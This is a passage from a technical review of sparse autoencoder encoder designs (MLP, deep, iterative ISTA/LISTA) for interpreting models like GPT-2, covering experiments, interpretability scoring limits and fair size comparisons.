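These data are simpler than a language model's activations. There is no noise, and features are active independently of one another except that the total number active is fixed at three. The main experiments have twice as many features as dimensions, and the largest run has five times as many. The dictionaries that O'Neill and colleagues later trained on GPT-2 Small have 22 times as many. They acknowledge that constant sparsity and uncorrelated features may not capture real data, and say that future work should include TopK and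 JumpReLU encoders.

The missing encoders matter because older SAEs, which use a ReLU and penalize the sum of strengths, can do very badly even on simple data. In *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, Plascencia (2026) trained 200 such SAEs on activations built from 256 features in 64 dimensions. Reconstruction was almost perfect, but no run recovered the whole dictionary. In the 20 runs with independent features, the SAEs activated about 123 features per input, compared with a true number of 8, and the median cosine similarity between a true direction and the closest learned one was 0.58. In another setting, doubling the training time changed almost nothing.

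A TopK encoder with k = 8 cannot activate 123 features, so it avoids this particular failure without an extra layer. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) compares TopK with the older kind of SAE on identical synthetic activations. With about four features active per input, TopK recovered all 22 features that the underlying toy network represented well, while the older kind recovered 77%. Korznikov and colleagues also report near-perfect recovery with TopK when all features were equally frequent, but almost none with JumpReLU or BatchTopK, so newer encoders are not always better.

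These differences are at least as large as the gains O'Neill and colleagues obtained from an MLP, so an MLP might add little to a well-chosen single-layer encoder. But it might also yield similar gains, since the proof that one layer is inexact also covers TopK. A direct test would be to train an MLP and a single layer with the same TopK output, on the same data and at the same L0.

### Later tests with stronger encoders

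The closest later experiment uses a learned multi-step encoder instead of an ordinary MLP. In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) generated 768-dimensional activations from 4,096 random directions. Their encoder computes a code, multiplies it by a trained matrix, adds the result to the original scores and selects the top k again, for five steps in all. The matrix lets each active feature adjust the scores of the others.

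They also replaced TopK with AbsTopK, which keeps the k scores that are largest in absolute value and so allows negative strengths. Their true strengths were normally distributed, as in the experiments of O'Neill and colleagues. They trained each kind of SAE several times and measured how well the results agreed. AbsTopK alone raised the average cosine similarity between matched directions from 0.61 to 0.94. Much of an encoder's apparent weakness on such data may therefore come from its inability to output negative strengths.

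The extra steps still made a large difference. With AbsTopK and one layer, the sets of active features in two runs overlapped by 0.49, measured as the number active in both divided by the number active in either. With five steps the overlap was 0.997, and the mean squared reconstruction error fell from 0.318 to 0.001. The five-step version also had a penalty on overlapping directions, but this penalty changed almost nothing when Nelson and colleagues added it to the single-layer encoder. When they drew the directions from clusters, so that some overlapped more, the overlap between the sets of active features was 0.87 for the five-step encoder and 0.50 for the single-layer encoder with the same penalty.

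These scores do not directly measure recovery of the true features, because two SAEs can agree and both be wrong. But near-perfect agreement with almost no reconstruction error makes recovery likely, because the true dictionary is itself a solution with no error. The result suggests that stronger encoders are not generally limited to the small gain O'Neill and colleagues found without supervision. Nelson and colleagues trained on about 82 million fresh examples instead of reusing 1,024, which would greatly reduce overfitting, and their encoder has a structure suited to sparse coding.

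The advantage did not carry over to real activations. On Pythia-160M, a small language model, the five-step encoder again reconstructed better than the single layer, but the overlap between runs fell from 0.53 to 0.38. Nelson and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of optimisation.

*SynthSAEBench*, a synthetic benchmark by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with correlations between features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested modern single-layer SAEs and a matching-pursuit SAE, but no MLP encoder. Matching pursuit gave the best reconstruction but recovered the features poorly. As the features overlapped more, its reconstruction improved further while its recovery worsened. They conclude that a more expressive encoder can exploit chance overlaps between directions. On the same benchmark, however, Vafaii and colleagues found that a different iterative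 method learned better dictionaries than the single-layer SAEs, and that its lead grew as overlap increased.

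## Multilayer encoders on GPT-2 activations

O'Neill and colleagues also tested an MLP encoder on a language model, where nobody knows the true features. It reconstructed the activations of GPT-2 Small slightly better than a standard encoder while using fewer active features, and its features received much higher interpretability scores. In an earlier run of the same comparison, it also reconstructed the activations better, but its features didn't score higher on interpretability. The MLP model was about six times as large as the standard one, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the extra layer from the effect of the extra size.

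### The experiment

O'Neill and colleagues trained three models on GPT-2's layer 9 residual stream activations, using 406 million tokens of OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages. Each model had a dictionary of 16,896 features. The first was a standard SAE. The second had an MLP encoder with a hidden layer of 8,448 units and an ordinary linear decoder. The third used the locally competitive algorithm (LCA), a sparse-coding method in which active features suppress others with overlapping directions.

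| Method | Normalised error | L0 | Dead features | Median F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard SAE | 0.061 | 35.66 | 11% | about 0.6 |
| MLP encoder | 0.055 | 31.13 | 22% | 0.83 |
| LCA | 0.070 | about 18.56 | none | about 0.6 |

The MLP's error was 10% lower than the SAE's, even with 13% fewer active features. LCA used about half as many active features as the SAE and had a 15% higher error, so a single run of each isn't enough to tell which is better at equal sparsity. The L0 for LCA counts only features whose strengths are above a threshold.

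The last column gives the interpretability scores, from 500 features per method. For each feature, GPT-4 received the ten examples that activated the feature most strongly, with the peak token marked, and the tokens that the feature's decoder direction makes more likely in GPT-2's output. GPT-4 wrote an explanation, and a second instance used it to judge ten new examples, five that activated the feature and five that didn't. The F1 score combines precision (the share of accepted examples that activated the feature) with recall (the share of activating examples that were accepted).

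It is unclear what score a useless explanation would get, because the reported scores fit different ways of calculating F1. With an ordinary F1, a judge that accepted all ten examples without reading them would score 0.67, from a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1. This is higher than the SAE's median, which would suggest that the explanations of typical SAE features were almost useless. But two of the paper's example features score 0.899, which is impossible for an ordinary F1 with five examples of each kind. One mistake in ten would give this score if O'Neill and colleagues calculated F1 separately for the activating and non-activating examples and averaged the two. Accepting everything would then score only 0.33. However, the MLP's median of 0.83 fits the ordinary F1 better.

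### An earlier run without the gain in interpretability

An earlier version of the paper compared an SAE and an MLP on the same layer, with the same number of tokens and features. The MLP's hidden layer was half as wide, with 4,224 units, and there was no LCA model.

| Earlier run | Normalised error | L0 | Dead features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard SAE | 0.062 | 39.55 | 71% |
| MLP encoder | 0.051 | 40.20 | 66% |

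The MLP again had lower reconstruction error, this time by 18%, at nearly the same sparsity. But after scoring 200 features per method, O'Neill and colleagues described the two sets as comparably interpretable. The abstract of the published paper instead claims that more expressive encoders "achieve greater interpretability".

The smaller sample does not explain the difference. If F1 scores have a standard deviation of about 0.25, the difference between two medians of 200 features has a standard error of about 0.03. A gap of 0.23, as in the later run, would have been obvious.

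One possible explanation is the wider hidden layer, since wider MLPs also recovered features better on synthetic data. Another is a change in training that raised the share of the SAE's features that were alive from 29% in the earlier run to 89% in the later one. The MLP had a larger share of dead features than the SAE in the later run but a smaller share in the earlier one, so its higher share may not be typical of MLP encoders. *The Price of Amortized inference in Sparse Autoencoders* describes trade-offs between dead features and other faults of SAEs under a common constraint on reconstruction and sparsity, which is another reason not to judge an encoder by its dead features at one setting.

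O'Neill and colleagues say that the gap in interpretability needs explaining. The obvious explanation is that a more accurate encoder activates each feature on a more coherent set of inputs. LCA's score is evidence against this, because LCA also corrects for interference between features but scored no better than the SAE. That evidence is inconclusive, since LCA learned a different dictionary and its code was much sparser.

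### Selection and statistics

Dead features also affect the interpretability scores, because researchers can only score features that activate. If the features that die would have been the hardest to explain, a method with more dead features gets a higher median score from the features that remain.

This effect is probably too small to account for the whole gap. If the MLP had kept as many features alive as the SAE, and every additional feature had scored below all the others, its median would be the score now at about the 43rd percentile of its living features. That would probably not bring the MLP down to the SAE's level, though it depends on how many features score between 0.6 and 0.83, just below the present median. The MLP's features were also no rarer than the SAE's. In both models, an average living feature was active on about 0.24% of tokens (L0 divided by the number of living features).

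The reported significance test contains an error or an unexplained step. The January 2025 version of the paper gives a Kruskal–Wallis statistic of H = 1856.33 for the difference between the three methods. This test ranks all the scores together and checks whether some methods have higher ranks than others. With n scores and the usual correction for ties, the statistic is

H = (n − 1) × (variation in ranks between methods) / (total variation in ranks)

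The fraction can't exceed 1, so H can't exceed n − 1. Three methods with 500 features each give 1,500 scores, so H can be at most 1,499. Either the test used more than one number per feature, for example a separate result for each of the ten examples, or the value of H is wrong.

The difference would probably still be significant with a corrected statistic, because a gap of 0.23 between medians of 500 features is far larger than sampling error. The more serious problem is that O'Neill and colleagues report no repeat runs. All 500 MLP features come from the same trained model, so they show that this model differs from this SAE, but not how much the result would vary with another random initialisation. The difference between the two versions of the paper suggests that the result could vary a lot with the training set-up.

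### The missing comparison at equal size

The standard SAE has 768 × 16,896 weights in its encoder and the same number in its decoder, or about 26 million in total. The MLP encoder has 768 × 8,448 weights in its first layer and 8,448 × 16,896 in its second, or about 149 million, which is more than the roughly 124 million parameters of GPT-2 Small. With the decoder, the total is about 162 million.

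The computation grows by the same factor. According to the operation counts in the paper's appendix, the MLP model takes about 6.2 times as much computation per activation as the SAE. O'Neill and colleagues claim in their lay summary that better encoders use "only slightly more computation", but this is not true of the GPT-2 experiment.

Making the SAE larger might have improved it without adding a hidden layer. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2025), from OpenAI, trained TopK SAEs with single-layer encoders and up to 16 million features on GPT-4 activations. Reconstruction error fell predictably as computation increased, and larger SAEs were generally better on several measures of feature quality. These results do not show how much GPT-2's SAE would have improved, but they imply that a gain can be attributed to depth only if the SAEs being compared are matched in size or computation.

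There are at least three ways to make the comparison fair. One is to shrink the MLP. With about 735 hidden units and the same 16,896 features, the model would have 26 million weights, like the SAE. Because the dictionary size stays fixed, any difference must come from the encoder or its effect on training. The hidden layer would be slightly narrower than the activation, so it might discard information. But in the larger synthetic experiment, where the encoders trained on the true codes, encoders with modest hidden layers beat the standard encoder.

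Another option is to enlarge the SAE until it also has 162 million weights, which would give it about 105,600 features. This comparison is harder to interpret because a larger dictionary can divide the same concepts more finely, so the features change as well as the encoder. The third option is to leave both models as they are and train the SAE on about 2.5 billion tokens instead of 406 million. This equalises the computation used for training, but not the computation needed to run the models afterwards.

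The comparison should also use a good SAE, but O'Neill and colleagues used only the older ReLU kind. Single-layer encoders can score well on interpretability tests. Korznikov and colleagues trained BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, and obtained an average accuracy of 0.90 when a language model judged equal numbers of activating and non-activating passages. This result is not directly comparable with the F1 scores on GPT-2 because both the model and the metric differ.

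A more expressive encoder might not perform better, even in a fair comparison. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* points out that the amortisation gap is zero only if the encoder is expressive enough and trained well enough. A wide MLP meets the first condition more easily, but it has more weights to train.

### What interpretability scores can and cannot show

A feature with a high score has an understandable label, which is useful to a researcher, but it may not reflect anything the network learned.

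Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. They took Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and replaced their weights with random numbers, keeping the mean and variance of each weight matrix. Then they trained TopK SAEs on the original and randomised models, and used Meta's Llama 3.1 70B to explain 100 features from each SAE. To score the explanations, they gave the language model passages with marked tokens and had it judge whether the marks fitted the explanation. O'Neill and colleagues used the same kind of test.

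The randomised models scored close to the trained ones, and both scored far above a control in which every token received a new random vector each time it appeared. This suggests that random models do well because the same word always enters the network as the same vector. Random layers still produce related activations for the word "than", for example, so an SAE can find a feature for it that is easy to explain.

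Heap and colleagues did find a difference when they measured how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens. In trained models, features became less tied to individual tokens in later layers, whereas in randomised models they stayed concentrated on one or a few tokens in every layer. The interpretability scores did not capture this difference.

An encoder could therefore improve its score by producing more features for individual words. Two of the three example MLP features that O'Neill and colleagues print activate on single words, "to" before a verb of purpose and "than" in comparisons. One of the three SAE features activates on "first" in the phrase "first come, first served basis". Six examples are too few to characterise the dictionaries as a whole, but the measure used by Heap and colleagues could test the idea. Another test is to train both kinds of encoder on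 activations from a randomised GPT-2. If the MLP had the same advantage there, its higher score on the trained GPT-2 would not be evidence that it had found more of what GPT-2 learned.

Korznikov and colleagues found a similar problem without randomising the language model. Their BatchTopK SAE with dictionary directions held near random starting values scored 0.88 instead of 0.90. Scores fell more when they fixed the encoder's directions at random values and trained only the thresholds and the decoder, though about 30% of those features still scored above 0.7. Interpretability scores thus respond to a bad encoder but hardly at all to poorly learned dictionary directions. The gap between 0.6 and 0.83 probably reflects a real difference in which inputs activate the features, but it is little evidence of whether the MLP's directions are closer to the true ones.

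The choice of non-activating examples also affects the score. Korznikov and colleagues used 50 random ones for each feature. Suppose GPT-4 had described the SAE's "first come, first served" feature as the word "first". Random passages would seldom have that word marked, so the description would get an almost perfect score. Non-activating examples with "first" in other phrases would expose the mistake.

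Tests with equal numbers of activating and non-activating examples also do not show how often an explanation would be wrong in ordinary text. For example, a feature might be active on 0.24% of tokens, the average in the GPT-2 experiment, and its explanation might fit every activation but also 5% of all other tokens. With five random examples of each kind, the explanation's F1 would average about 0.98, but in ordinary text only about one in 22 tokens that fit the explanation would activate the feature.

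Similar negative examples might improve the MLP's score relative to the other encoders. Its theoretical advantage is that it can switch a feature off when the apparent signal comes from an overlapping feature, and overlapping features are likely to be active on related text. Random negatives rarely test this ability. But random negatives could also inflate the MLP's score if its features are broad and its explanations vague. One of its printed explanations, "concrete and functional nouns or specific actions that are often part of a list", scored 0.899.

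GPT-4 explains each feature from its ten strongest activations, which are a tiny share of the total. In a test set of 13.1 million tokens, the size used for the earlier run, a feature active on 0.24% of tokens would activate about 31,000 times. Weak activations are more likely to come from interference, so a feature can look coherent in its strongest examples but be unreliable elsewhere. Sampling examples from the full range of strengths, for both the explanation and the test, would show whether the MLP removes these weak false activations.

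### Later work on real models

No published study appears to have repeated the GPT-2 comparison or to have tested an MLP encoder with a linear decoder on a language or vision model at equal size or computation. The closest experiments also change something else. Abraham's deep SAE, for example, has extra decoder layers, and the five-step encoder of Nelson and colleagues repeatedly passes information between features.

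Two other papers control for more of the differences between the SAEs they compare, but neither uses MLPs. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) includes a test on Pythia-70M that compares ordinary dictionaries, at equal parameter counts, with ones whose directions have only a few nonzero entries, in fixed positions. This test concerns how much storage a dictionary needs rather than the depth of the encoder. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) compares a matching-pursuit encoder with ReLU and TopK encoders on a four-layer language model trained on simple children's stories. All three SAEs have the same number of features and about 100 active per input, which removes two of the differences that complicate the GPT-2 results.

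## Deep sparse autoencoders

Armaan Abraham went further than O'Neill and colleagues by adding layers on both sides of the sparse layer, which makes the decoder nonlinear too. In February 2025 he reported that these deep SAEs reconstructed the activations of GPT-2 Small better than a shallow SAE, and that their features scored about as well on interpretability. He argued that this would be surprising if superposition were the whole reason SAEs work. The deep SAEs were larger and had more dead features, so his experiments don't show which kind is better. Superposition can explain the result more easily than he suggested.

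### The architecture

With one extra layer on each side, a deep SAE computes

h = ReLU(W₁x + b₁)

f = TopK(ReLU(W₂h + b₂))

g = ReLU(V₁f + c₁)

x̂ = V₂g + c₂

Here f is the code, and h and g are dense layers, in which many units can be active at once. Without the ReLUs in the dense layers, W₂W₁ and V₂V₁ would each reduce to a single matrix, and the SAE could compute only what a shallow one can.

In *Deep sparse autoencoders yield interpretable features too*, Abraham made the layer widths symmetric, which let him start each decoder matrix from the same values as the matching encoder matrix. He fixed the columns of every decoder matrix at length one and found that this reduced dead features and stabilised training, particularly in deeper SAEs. He also penalised the mean square of the feature strengths, a method he calls activation decay. The penalty for one strength of 2 is twice the penalty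 for two strengths of 1, so activation decay may prevent a few features from dominating the code.

In a shallow SAE, fixed column lengths prevent training from reducing such a penalty just by rescaling weights, but in a deep SAE they only partly prevent this. A feature can feed weakly into all 1,536 units of a hidden layer, and if those units all push the output in the same direction, their combined effect is √1,536, or about 39, times the feature's strength. The same penalty coefficient may therefore constrain a deep SAE less than a shallow one.

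### What a nonlinear decoder changes

In a standard SAE, raising the strength of feature i by 1 always adds the same column to the reconstruction. In a deep SAE, the feature acts through hidden units, and each unit passes its input on only if the total is positive. The other active features help determine whether it is. As long as no hidden unit switches on or off, the direction of feature i is

V₂Mvᵢ

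where vᵢ is the i-th column of V₁ and M is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for every hidden unit that is on and a 0 for every unit that is off. A feature can thus have a different direction for each pattern of hidden units.

Suppose one hidden unit in the decoder receives f₁ + f₂ − 1. If only one feature is active, with strength 1, the unit outputs 0. If both are active with strength 1, it outputs 1 and can add a third direction to the reconstruction. A linear decoder would need a third feature to add that direction, which would take up one of the k places in the code.

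The strength of a feature can also carry more information. A hidden unit that receives f₁ − 2 does nothing until the strength of feature 1 exceeds 2, and then it adds a new direction. Weak and strong activations of the same feature could then represent different things. L0 counts one active feature in both cases, so comparing a deep SAE with a shallow one at equal L0 is less fair than comparing two SAEs with linear decoders that way.

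Researchers can still intervene on a deep SAE's feature by changing its strength in the code, decoding the original and edited codes, and adding the difference to the activation. But this difference is specific to that input, so there is no single vector to reuse on other inputs.

A decoder can be nonlinear and still give each feature a main direction. *PolySAE* (Koromilas, Demou and colleagues, 2026) keeps the standard encoder and a linear decoder term, and adds terms for the products of two or three feature strengths. Its example is "Starbucks", which a model might represent with a "star" feature, a "coffee" feature and a correction that applies only when both are active. To steer GPT-2 Small towards such combined concepts, the researchers added the main directions of the two features to its activations. This raised the target word in the model's ranking of next words on 230 of 324 prompts.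 For 21 of the 27 concepts, steering with these directions worked better on average than steering with directions from a standard SAE.

Logan Riggs, a commenter, asked Abraham whether the better results came from the extra layers before the sparse layer or from those after it. Abraham had tried an MLP encoder with a linear decoder early on but had not studied it in depth, partly because interpretable features from an SAE with a nonlinear decoder would be more surprising. *PolySAE*, by Koromilas and colleagues, helps answer the question by testing the opposite combination, a linear encoder with a nonlinear decoder, on GPT-2 Small after layer 8, where Abraham also worked. With TopK, the nonlinear decoder left the squared error slightly higher, at 0.55 instead of 0.52, but made single features much better at classifying texts, with a mean F1 of 77.9% instead of 67.1%.

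O'Neill and colleagues, by contrast, reduced the error with a nonlinear encoder and a linear decoder. Together, the two results suggest that Abraham's improvement in reconstruction comes mainly from the encoder. This inference is uncertain because the product terms in *PolySAE* typically pass through only 64 shared dimensions, so its decoder is much less flexible than Abraham's.

### Reconstruction and interpretability on GPT-2 Small

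In his first experiment, Abraham compared a shallow SAE with a deep SAE that had one extra layer in both the encoder and the decoder. Both had 12,288 features. The deep SAE had lower normalised error at equal k. He applied activation decay to both SAEs, but used resampling, which gives dead features new weights, only on the shallow one. If this difference mattered, it probably helped the shallow SAE.

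Abraham called the result unsurprising because deep SAEs are strictly more expressive. This holds for his second experiment, where the hidden layers next to the input and output had 1,536 units, twice the 768 entries in GPT-2's activations. A layer of that width can store the positive and negative parts of every entry separately, so the sparse layer can compute the same scores as a shallow encoder. The decoder can reproduce a linear decoder in the same way. A deep SAE of this width can therefore copy any shallow SAE with the same number of features, and it can have a higher error only if training fails to find a good solution.

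The second experiment compared the interpretability of three SAEs, each with 24,576 features and k = 128. All three used activation decay, and this time the shallow SAE had no resampling. The weight counts below are calculated from the layer widths and exclude biases.

| SAE | Widths of the layers between input and output | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Shallow | 24,576 | 38 million |
| One extra layer per side | 1,536; 24,576; 1,536 | 78 million |
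| Two extra layers per side | 1,536; 3,072; 24,576; 3,072; 1,536 | 163 million |

Abraham scored the features with software from the research group EleutherAI, described in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024). As in the GPT-2 comparison by O'Neill and colleagues, one language model explains a feature and a second model applies the explanation. The software uses two tests. In detection, the second model predicts whether the feature activates anywhere in a passage. In fuzzing, it is given passages with some words marked and predicts whether the marked words are the ones that activate the feature.

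Fuzzing and detection catch different mistakes. Suppose a feature activates on "the" in legal documents, and the explanation mentions only the word "the". The explanation will do well on fuzzing if the incorrect marks are on other words, but badly on detection, because nearly every passage contains "the". Paulo and colleagues recommend using both tests for this reason.

Both deep SAEs scored slightly higher than the shallow one on detection and no lower on the other test. This may be because their features depend more on the subject of a passage and less on individual words. Abraham left open whether deeper SAEs find more abstract features. He printed sample passages for four features of the smaller deep SAE, including a very narrow one he described as the word "the" and a broad one he described as "refusal, acceptance, requests, desire".

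Abraham trained on 7.5 billion tokens, about 18 times as many as O'Neill and colleagues, so undertraining is less of a concern. The deeper SAEs' larger size is still a concern, and he suggested controlling for it by giving them fewer features. With the same hidden widths, the smaller deep SAE would match the shallow SAE's 38 million weights at about 11,500 features, and the larger one at about 4,200. The dictionaries would then differ greatly in size, which can itself affect interpretability.

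The choice of k may also matter. *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets to Preserve Interpretability and Accuracy* (2025) reports that TopK SAEs tend to score lower on detection with k = 128 than with k = 32. Abraham may therefore have tested the shallow SAE at a k that lowers its score. But the deep SAE needs fewer active features to reach the same error, so in a comparison at equal error it could use a smaller k, which might raise its score. Small differences in these scores should be treated with caution, since *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) attributes most of their variance to choices in the scoring pipeline.

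Lucia Quirke, who replied to Abraham about EleutherAI's tools, suggested weighting each score by how often the feature activates. An unweighted average can hide a few features that are frequent and incoherent. If 100 of the 24,576 features were each active on half of all tokens, they would supply 50 of the 128 activations on an average token, or 39%, but count for only 0.4% of the average score. She also suggested comparing explanations written from a feature's weak activations with those written from its strong ones. This would be especially useful for deep SAEs, whose decoders can give weak and strong activations different meanings.

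### More dead features with depth

The share of dead features tended to rise with depth, which Abraham called his biggest technical challenge. It was also one of his reasons for not claiming that either kind of SAE is more interpretable. The scoring software silently leaves out dead features, but Abraham was more concerned about the effect on the living ones. When k is fixed, the same number of activations is spread over fewer living features. With all 24,576 alive, an average feature is active on 0.52% of tokens. If half were dead, an average living feature would be active on 1.04%, and the living features might be broader. It is hard to predict whether this would raise or lower their scores. Abraham thought that deep SAEs might prove more interpretable once the number of dead features was under control.

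*On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) explains why dead features in a TopK SAE tend to stay dead. Training updates a feature's encoder weights only on inputs where TopK selects that feature, so a feature that TopK never selects gets no gradient and cannot move to a more useful direction.

Abraham did not explain why depth makes this worse, but one cause could be that the hidden layer changes during training. In a shallow SAE, the inputs to the sparse layer are GPT-2's activations, which stay fixed. In a deep SAE, they are the outputs of a layer that is still being trained. A change in that layer can lower a feature's scores until TopK stops selecting it, and the feature's own weights then can't adapt. This explanation is uncertain because further changes in the layer could also bring the feature back.

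Activation decay doesn't act on dead features directly, because their strengths are already zero. Abraham later found a penalty that does. He averaged each feature's score before TopK over a batch of inputs and penalised the spread of these averages. Since the penalty applies before the selection, it can raise the score of a feature that TopK never picks. He wrote that it had "basically eliminated" his problem with dead features with little increase in error, but he gave no figures. He does not appear to have published a repeat of the interpretability tests with this penalty.

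Quirke recommended other remedies that had worked for her group. One was to replace the optimiser, the algorithm that updates the weights, with Muon or Signum, which also cut training time by about half. Another was to start with a large k and lower it steadily during training, so that more features can learn early on.

### The argument about superposition

Abraham's case against superposition as a complete explanation has four steps.

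1. If superposition fully explains the success of SAEs, an activation is a sum of clean feature directions, and a single projection onto a larger set of directions separates them.
2. Extra dense layers should then jumble the features together again and make them hard to interpret.
3. The features of deep SAEs are about as interpretable as those of shallow ones.
4. Superposition is therefore not the whole explanation.

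In the second step, he claimed only that interpretable features would be somewhat unlikely. Before the experiments, he had suspected that superposition was not a sufficient explanation for the success of SAEs, and he wrote that the results neither strongly confirm this suspicion nor count against it. He suggested that if there is another reason, it might be that people prefer sparse representations.

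The second step is the weakest. As shown above, deep SAEs of these widths can copy a shallow SAE exactly, so extra layers need not jumble anything. An additional encoder layer can also remove interference that a single layer cannot, so the superposition hypothesis predicts cleaner features from a deeper encoder, the opposite of what Abraham expected.

Abraham's expectation is more reasonable for the decoder. If activations are sums of feature directions, a linear decoder is sufficient, and with a nonlinear one, training can settle on codes that don't correspond to the true features. But training may leave the decoder almost linear in practice, and he did not measure how much a feature's direction varies between inputs.

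The third step relies on interpretability scores, and Heap and colleagues showed the limits of these scores using randomised language models. But their experiments also support Abraham's conclusion, because if SAEs score well on networks with random weights, the scores can't depend entirely on features that training has placed in superposition.

Abraham offered an alternative explanation that is consistent with superposition. The encoder's extra layers might group features that often occur together, and the decoder's extra layers might separate them. For example, a model might have one feature for legal text and another for formal language, which are usually active together. A deep SAE could represent both with one entry in the code, freeing the other entry for something else. This would lower the error at equal k, and the combined feature would still be easy to explain. A linear decoder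 can also combine two features if the ratio of their strengths is constant, by using a weighted sum of their directions as one column. A nonlinear decoder can combine them even when the ratio varies with the overall strength.

To test this explanation, researchers could compute the direction V₂Mvᵢ of a deep feature on many inputs and write it as a combination of directions from a shallow SAE. If the deep SAE groups features, the same few shallow directions should appear each time, and the matching shallow features should be active together unusually often. If the direction changes across inputs without such a pattern, grouping is not the explanation. A second test could use synthetic data whose true features are independent. Grouping helps little on such data, so any lead that a deep SAE still has over an MLP encoder with a linear decoder must have another cause.

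Koromilas and colleagues found in *PolySAE* that the strength of the interaction between two features hardly correlated with how often they were active together (r = 0.06), so the nonlinear part of that decoder does more than track common pairs. This evidence bears only indirectly on Abraham's explanation, because *PolySAE* measures interactions between features with separate entries in the code, whereas grouping would merge the features into one entry before the decoder.

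### Stacked sparse layers

Extra layers can also be sparse. In a comment on *Deep sparse autoencoders yield interpretable features too*, Quirke described stacking TopK layers on one layer of TinyStories-8M, a very small language model trained on children's stories. The layers had residual connections, so each added its output to a running total. The training command she posted sets k to 32 and makes the dictionary 64 times as wide as the activation.

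She wrote that going from one layer to five reduced the "fraction of variance explained" by 84%. She must have meant the unexplained fraction, since she presented the change as an improvement. If one layer left 10% of the variance unexplained, five would leave 1.6%. The share of dead features again rose with the number of layers, but a lower learning rate reduced it to about 3% without hurting performance.

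The improvement is large, but it doesn't show that depth helps. If each layer keeps 32 features, a stack of five layers uses up to 160 per input. Quirke noted that a single layer five times as wide, with five times the k, brought similar gains. She did not report interpretability scores for the stack.

*Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) studies a related method called boosting, which trains SAEs one after another, each on the part of the activation that the earlier ones failed to reconstruct. The sum of their reconstructions equals the output of one SAE with all their features, so every feature keeps a fixed direction, unlike in Abraham's design. But the combined encoder is nonlinear, because the second SAE computes its feature scores from x − x̂₁, where x̂₁ is the first SAE's reconstruction. The features found by earlier SAEs therefore affect the scores of features in later ones.

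## Encoders that refine the code step by step

An iterative encoder computes a code, reconstructs the activation from it, uses the error to adjust the code, and repeats. This is roughly what boosting does with several SAEs, but an iterative encoder uses a single dictionary. The dictionary can come from a trained SAE, so researchers can replace only the encoder and measure how much of the error the original encoder caused. On language models, this replacement has cut squared reconstruction error by a few percent to about 40%, but the most accurate methods run hundreds or thousands of times slower than a standard encoder.

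### ISTA on two overlapping directions

For a fixed dictionary with columns of length one, sparse coding looks for the non-negative code s that minimises

½‖x − D̂s‖² + λ Σᵢ sᵢ

ISTA alternates between two moves. It first changes s in the direction that reduces the squared error fastest, which is D̂ᵀ(x − D̂s), the dot product of every feature's direction with the current error. Then it subtracts a small amount from each strength and sets negative results to zero. This gives the update introduced earlier:

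s ← ReLU(s + ηD̂ᵀ(x − D̂s) − ηλ)

The first step from s = 0 is again a standard encoder with tied weights, meaning that its matrix is the transpose of the decoder's, here multiplied by η. Later steps apply the same matrix to the error instead of the activation and add the result to the existing code.

These later steps solve the earlier problem of features i and j, whose directions have a dot product of 0.3. With η = 1 and λ = 0.1, ISTA handles both of the inputs that no single threshold could:

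| Step | Only j present (strength 5) | Only i present (strength 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | j = 4.90, i = 1.40 | j = 0.20, i = 0.90 |
| 2 | j = 4.48, i = 0 | j = 0, i = 0.84 |
| 3 | j = 4.90, i = 0.06 | j = 0, i = 0.90 |
| Limit | j = 4.90, i = 0 | j = 0, i = 0.90 |

On the first input, step 2 subtracts 0.3 × 4.9 = 1.47 from feature i's score of 1.5, because feature j already accounts for that much of it. The remaining 0.03 is less than λ, so the ReLU sets feature i to zero. Feature i becomes active again in step 3 because step 2 lowered feature j too far, then returns to zero and stays there. The penalty leaves the estimates of both true strengths 0.1 too low, the same shrinkage that affects SAEs trained with this penalty.

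ISTA converges if η is below 2/L, where L is the largest eigenvalue of D̂ᵀD̂. The usual choice is 1/L. *Accelerating Hierarchical Sparse Predictive Coding with Hybrid Amortized Inference* (Fujita, 2026) adapts this choice to a multilayer sparse-coding model of images. L is 1.3 in the example, but it grows as a dictionary becomes more crowded. It is about 32 for 16,896 random directions in 768 dimensions, the sizes in the GPT-2 experiment by O'Neill and colleagues. Each step can then make only a small correction, so ISTA needs many steps.

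### Momentum and learned steps

FISTA speeds up the search with momentum. Before each step, it moves the code further in the direction of its last change, then computes the correction from there. If the last step raised a strength by 0.5 and the momentum factor is 0.8, FISTA first raises the strength by another 0.4. The factor starts at zero and approaches one. After t steps, the upper bound on the gap between the loss and its minimum shrinks in proportion to 1/t for ISTA and 1/t² for FISTA.

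LISTA, which Karol Gregor and Yann LeCun introduced in 2010, instead learns the steps. Multiplying out the ISTA update gives

s ← ReLU(Bx + As − θ)

with B = ηD̂ᵀ, A = I − ηD̂ᵀD̂ and θ = ηλ. For two different features, the entry Aᵢⱼ is −η(dᵢ·dⱼ), which is how much an active feature j changes the score of feature i. In ISTA, the dictionary determines all of these numbers. LISTA fixes the number of steps in advance and trains A, B and the thresholds like the weights of any other network.

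The result is a deep encoder whose layers each hold an estimate of the code and receive the activation again through Bx. An MLP encoder must learn how to use its hidden units for corrections, whereas LISTA can start from ISTA's weights, as it does in Fujita's experiments. The five-step encoder of Nelson and colleagues has the same form but selects the top k scores instead of applying a threshold.

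Learned steps can work better than the same number of ISTA steps because training fits them to typical inputs. But LISTA has no general guarantee that further steps will improve the code. The matrix A is also large. With 16,896 features, it has about 285 million entries, nearly twice as many as the weights in the MLP encoder that O'Neill and colleagues trained on GPT-2.

### Choosing features one at a time

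Pursuit algorithms build the code by adding features. In each round, matching pursuit picks the feature whose direction has the largest dot product with the remaining error, and uses that dot product as the feature's strength.

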